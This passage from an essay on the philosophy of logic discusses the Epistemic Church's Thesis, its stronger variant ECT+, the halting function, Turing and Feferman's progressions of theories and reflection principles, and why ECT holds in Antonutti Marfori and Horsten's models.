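$$\forall x\,\exists y\,\Box\,\varphi(x,y) \;\rightarrow\; \text{some Turing machine computes the function that } \varphi \text{ defines.}$$

ECT⁺ applies whenever people can settle each case, while ECT also requires that they can *know* that they can settle every case. Since ECT⁺ says the function is recursive under a weaker condition, it is the stronger claim and the easier one to refute.

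ECT and ECT⁺ have very different consequences for $h$, which isn't recursive. ECT⁺ implies that there is some $n$ for which $M_n$ never stops but nobody can ever find this out. Kalmár mistakenly thought that Church's thesis had this consequence. ECT implies that people can't know a priori that every machine can be settled. Under ECT, an optimist who believes that people can settle each machine may still be right, but could never prove it.

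Horsten found a remark of Myhill's from 1952 that counts against Myhill's later proposal. No single technique tests all formulas for validity, but Myhill saw no reason to infer that there is a formula no technique can test. Similarly, he wrote, no man can see all women, but it doesn't follow that some woman is invisible to all men.

### A new axiom every year

Antonutti Marfori and Horsten describe how ECT⁺ could fail. In their scenario, a community of mathematicians never dies out, and each year it discovers an axiom that doesn't follow from its earlier ones. It also keeps a file on every machine. In year $t$ it simulates each of the first $t$ machines for $t$ steps, and it searches for proofs that those that haven't stopped never will.

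Suppose again, for the sake of illustration, that $M_1$, $M_2$, $M_5$ and $M_6$ are the only ones among the first eight machines that stop. Running the machines will settle those four. The files on the others might close like this:

| Year | New axiom | Machines it helps to prove will never stop |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $A_{10}$ | $M_0$ and $M_4$ |
| 11 | $A_{11}$ | none of the first eight |
| 12 | $A_{12}$ | $M_7$ |
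| … | … | … |
| 3,000 | $A_{3000}$ | $M_3$ |

If every file closes in some year, then each value of $h$ has a finite proof from finitely many axioms, and somebody eventually writes that proof down. So ∀$x$∃$y$□$\eta(x,y)$ is true. But $h$ isn't recursive, so ECT⁺ is false.

The community does not get these results by a single method. For each year $t$, some Turing machine lists everything the community knows by then, but it leaves some files open because no Turing machine computes $h$. No Turing machine can print the axioms $A_1, A_2, A_3, \ldots$ in order, either. If one could, a clerk could use the printout to close every file, and $h$ would be recursive.

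The two authors say that this scenario breaks none of their idealisations and that they cannot rule it out, though they don't claim it will happen. They conclude that ECT⁺ is "at present doubtful at best". This is a fair verdict, but the scenario requires more than an endless supply of new axioms. The axioms could form a list that no Turing machine prints and still never bear on $M_3$. For every file to close, people must keep finding axioms that are true and that, between them, bear on every machine. Gödel hoped that a developing understanding of sets would lead people to such axioms, but the scenario assumes only that people find them somehow.

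This scenario does not refute ECT. To refute ECT with $h$, people would have to know in some particular year that every file will close sooner or later. A thousand years of success would be good evidence of this, but only evidence from experience, and □ stands for knowledge by reasoning alone. They would need an argument that optimism about all machines is correct, and the scenario doesn't provide one.

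### Sequences of theories

As Kalmár noted, people who trust a theory can add the axiom that it is consistent. This is a fairly systematic source of new axioms, and repeating the step yields a sequence of stronger and stronger theories. Turing introduced such sequences in his 1939 thesis, which also contains the oracle. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), he meant them to overcome the incompleteness that Gödel had found.

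A *reflection principle* says, more generally, that what a theory $T$ proves is true. In its simpler form, for each sentence $A$, it says "if $T$ proves $A$, then $A$". If $A$ is "0 = 1", this amounts to saying that $T$ is consistent. *Uniform* reflection applies to formulas $A(x)$ as well:

$$\text{for every } x, \text{ if } T \text{ proves } A(x), \text{ then } A(x).$$

Suppose that $T$ proves each of $A(0)$, $A(1)$, $A(2)$ and so on, and also proves that it proves all of them, but can't prove "$A(x)$ for every $x$". Adding uniform reflection to $T$ makes the general statement provable.

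The sequence starts with the Peano axioms as $T_0$, and each $T_{\alpha+1}$ adds reflection for $T_\alpha$. At a limit stage such as $\omega$, which comes after all the finite stages, the theory contains everything from the earlier stages. People can get there without living through infinitely many years, because they can describe all the finite stages at once in a finite text and then accept reflection for the whole series.

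But they have to choose a description, and this choice turns out to be enormously important. A reflection principle refers to a theory through some description of its axioms, and two descriptions of the same axioms can lead to different results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions* gives an example that needs no infinite stages at all. Suppose $M_p$ never stops on input $p$, and describe a theory $T'$ as follows:

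- The axioms of $T'$ are the Peano axioms, and also "0 = 1" if $M_p$ ever stops on $p$.

Since $M_p$ never stops, $T'$ has exactly the Peano axioms. But "$T'$ is consistent" implies that $M_p$ never stops, because $T'$ would contain a false equation if $M_p$ stopped. So anyone who adds the consistency of $T'$ to ordinary arithmetic can prove in a few lines that $M_p$ never stops.

Turing proved this way that every true statement of this kind follows at stage $\omega + 1$, given a suitable description of the earlier stages. He needed stage $\omega$ only because his construction does not allow an odd description before then. Franzen (2003), in *Progressions of theories*, stresses that the proof does not use the infinitely many consistency axioms added along the way.

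This doesn't help anyone calculate $h$. People who trust the Peano axioms have a reason to accept that those axioms are consistent. But they have a reason to accept that $T'$ is consistent only if they know that it contains nothing beyond those axioms, and for that they must already know that $M_p$ never stops.

### Paths that reach every truth, and paths that don't

In 1962 Feferman proved a far stronger theorem about uniform reflection. For every true statement of arithmetic, the stages can be described so that some theory before stage $\omega^{\omega^{\omega+1}}$ proves it. He also showed that the theories along a single *path*, which fixes one description for each stage, can together prove all the truths of arithmetic.

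His proof was so difficult that few people know it. In *Feferman's completeness theorem* (2024; published in the *Bulletin of Symbolic Logic* in 2025), Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger give simpler proofs and work out how many stages are necessary. If a statement of the form "for every $a$ there is a $b$ such that for every $c$ …" is true, then $\omega + 1$ stages are enough, along a suitable ordering. But some true statements of the simpler form "for every $a$ there is a $b$ …" have no proof along any ordering of length $\omega$ or less. The number of stages is a poor measure of how hard a truth is to reach. For example, the twin prime conjecture has the simpler form, so if it is true, a proof of it exists at a very early stage for whoever has the right description.

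ECT⁺ is false if the community can know whatever is proved along Feferman's path. Each value of the halting function $h$, such as $h(7) = 0$, is a truth of arithmetic, so some stage on the path proves it. The community could then know every value of $h$, even though $h$ isn't recursive.

On many other paths, ECT⁺ is true. Feferman and the logician Clifford Spector found paths that run through all the *computable ordinals*, those a Turing machine can describe, and still miss some machines that never stop. Kreisel strengthened this result for any path through all the computable ordinals that is definable with a single generalisation over all sets of numbers. If the theories on such a path settle every case of a yes-or-no question about numbers, the answers form a recursive function. Kreisel's result does not apply to Feferman's complete path because that path ends early, at a point where no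 description can continue it.

Kreisel left the question open. He wrote that establishing his version of Church's thesis would require showing that no legitimate picture of mathematical reasoning contains a path like Feferman's, and that refuting it would require showing that all paths of the tamer kind are inadequate pictures of that reasoning.

The case against Feferman's path seems strong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recognising a stage that proves a given truth is at least as hard as recognising the truth itself, just as with $T'$. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) explains that identifying a complete path through all the computable ordinals is harder than identifying the set of all arithmetical truths. Franzen could not see how the completeness theorems bear on what people can know. A community that followed Feferman's path would need another source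 for its knowledge and would only be recording that knowledge in an odd form.

But this objection concerns reflection, and a new axiom about sets might come from elsewhere. So even if the objection discredits Feferman's path, the community that finds a new axiom every year could still be a counterexample to ECT⁺.

### Why ECT survives

Antonutti Marfori and Horsten show that ECT is true in every model they build from such sequences. They start from EA instead of the Peano axioms, because ECT has one □ inside another, and they take □$A$ to be true if some stage proves $A$. The argument is short:

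1. Suppose that □∀$x$∃$y$□$\varphi(x,y)$ is true. Then some stage $T_e$ proves ∀$x$∃$y$□$\varphi(x,y)$.
2. Each stage has the *numerical existence property*. If it proves ∀$x$∃$y$□$\varphi(x,y)$, then for every numeral $m$ there is a numeral $n$ such that this same stage proves $\varphi(m,n)$.
3. By Church's old argument about calculating within a logic, a Turing machine can find the value for any $m$ by listing the theorems of $T_e$. So the function is recursive.

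The outer □ is needed because it puts the answers for all inputs into one theory. Without it, each input may need its own stage, and a Turing machine may be unable to find the right stage.

Step 2 takes most of the effort. An ordinary theory can prove that a number with some property exists without proving of any particular number that it has the property. For example, it can trivially prove that $h(n)$ has a value without proving what that value is. To rule this out for □, the proof defines what it is for a theory to *realise* a formula. A theory realises □$A$ only if it both proves and realises $A$. Induction along the sequence then shows that every stage realises all of its own theorems. So if a stage proves ∀$x$∃$y$□$\varphi(x,y)$, then for each $m$ it realises □$\varphi(m,n)$ for some $n$, and must therefore prove $\varphi(m,n)$.

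ECT⁺ is also true in the models they construct, which softens the contrast with it a little. A recursive ordering lays out all the stages in advance, so one Turing machine could list everything that any stage proves. Still, step 3 needs a Turing machine for only one stage, so the reasoning should carry over to a path that no machine can follow as a whole, provided each stage has the numerical existence property. It doesn't carry over automatically to a community that adds whatever axioms it finds evident. If one year's axiom were that people can settle every machine, and they could know this a priori, then ECT would be false.

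Other results also suggest that ECT is a modest assumption. Robert Flagg proved in 1985 that it is consistent with EA, though consistency does not make it true. *Realizability Semantics for Quantified Modal Logic* (2015) extends his construction to parts of second-order arithmetic and to set theory. In *Two Proof-Theoretic Remarks on EA + ECT*, Halbach and Horsten (2000) show that any theorem of pure arithmetic provable in EA with ECT already follows from the Peano axioms with uniform reflection.

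Logicians have used EA to study what the community could know about itself. William Reinhardt showed that EA contradicts a formal version of "I am a Turing machine, and I know which one". He conjectured that EA is consistent with the weaker claim "I know that I am some Turing machine", and Timothy Carlson proved this conjecture. *A machine that knows its own code* (2013) adds that a truthful machine can know which machine it is if it doesn't know that it is truthful. This fits the weaker conclusion that Lucas's and Penrose's arguments still support.

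### Which version is about the community?

Antonutti Marfori and Horsten think that Kreisel should have used Shapiro's notion, with the outer □, although he seems to have preferred Myhill's. Their main reason is stability, since the truth of ECT⁺ depends on which path one chooses and the truth of ECT apparently doesn't. They also try to construct new computable functions by a diagonal argument, in a language with a predicate for truth. This works on Myhill's notion if people can recognise which formulas define computable functions, but the new function isn't guaranteed to qualify on Shapiro's.

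Stability is a good quality in a technical notion, but it doesn't show that the notion fits. Suppose the community closed every file on every machine without ever being able to prove that it would. By Shapiro's standard, $h$ would not be human-effectively computable under this description, even though people had found each of its values. Péter wanted a similar guarantee for the clerk's searches, but the usual definition of an effective method doesn't require one, so it would be strange to require one only from the community. ECT⁺ therefore seems the better formulation of Kreisel's question about what people can compute, even if it is much harder to decide.

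### How far ECT is from Church's thesis

The name "Epistemic Church's Thesis" is misleading. Shapiro and others introduced the principle as an approximation to Church's thesis, but the language of EA cannot describe methods. The principle's condition is about what people can know and doesn't require them to work by rote.

The converse of Church's Thesis is true, since every recursive function is effectively calculable, but the converse of ECT may well be false. Horsten argues this with an example much like the function $g$ from Goldbach's conjecture. Suppose the conjecture is true but nobody can ever know it. "Write 1" is still an effective method for $g$. Yet if we describe $g$ as the function that gives 1 if the conjecture is true and 0 if it is false, nobody can know its value for any input. If we describe it as "the function that always gives 1", people can know all its values. What people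 can know about a function therefore depends on how we describe it, whereas a rote method produces its values under any description.

ECT also leaves out some effective methods. Péter's search for the next pair of primes that differ by 2 always ends if the twin prime conjecture is true. If nobody can know that it is true, the search, described in those terms, doesn't meet ECT's condition. Horsten's own formulation therefore requires only that the function has *some* description for which people can know that any value it assigns to an input can be known. Every recursive function has such a description in the table of a Turing machine that computes it, so the converse of his version is clearly true.

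Church's thesis implies ECT only if something like another of Horsten's theses is true, namely that the only way to prove ∀$x$∃$y$□$\varphi(x,y)$ is to give an algorithm for the function. Horsten doubts that this is obvious, since somebody might prove the statement indirectly, by deriving a contradiction from its denial, without finding an algorithm. But he admits that it is very hard to imagine an actual case.

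So a community that refuted ECT⁺, or even ECT, would not thereby refute Church's thesis. The community has no effective method for $h$, only a growing stock of axioms, and it needs judgement to add the next one. If it handed its work over to clerks in year 3,000, it could leave them every axiom found so far, every proof, and the file on every machine. The clerks could continue the files by rote, but the community could not leave them instructions for finding the new axiom in year 3,001 and every later year.
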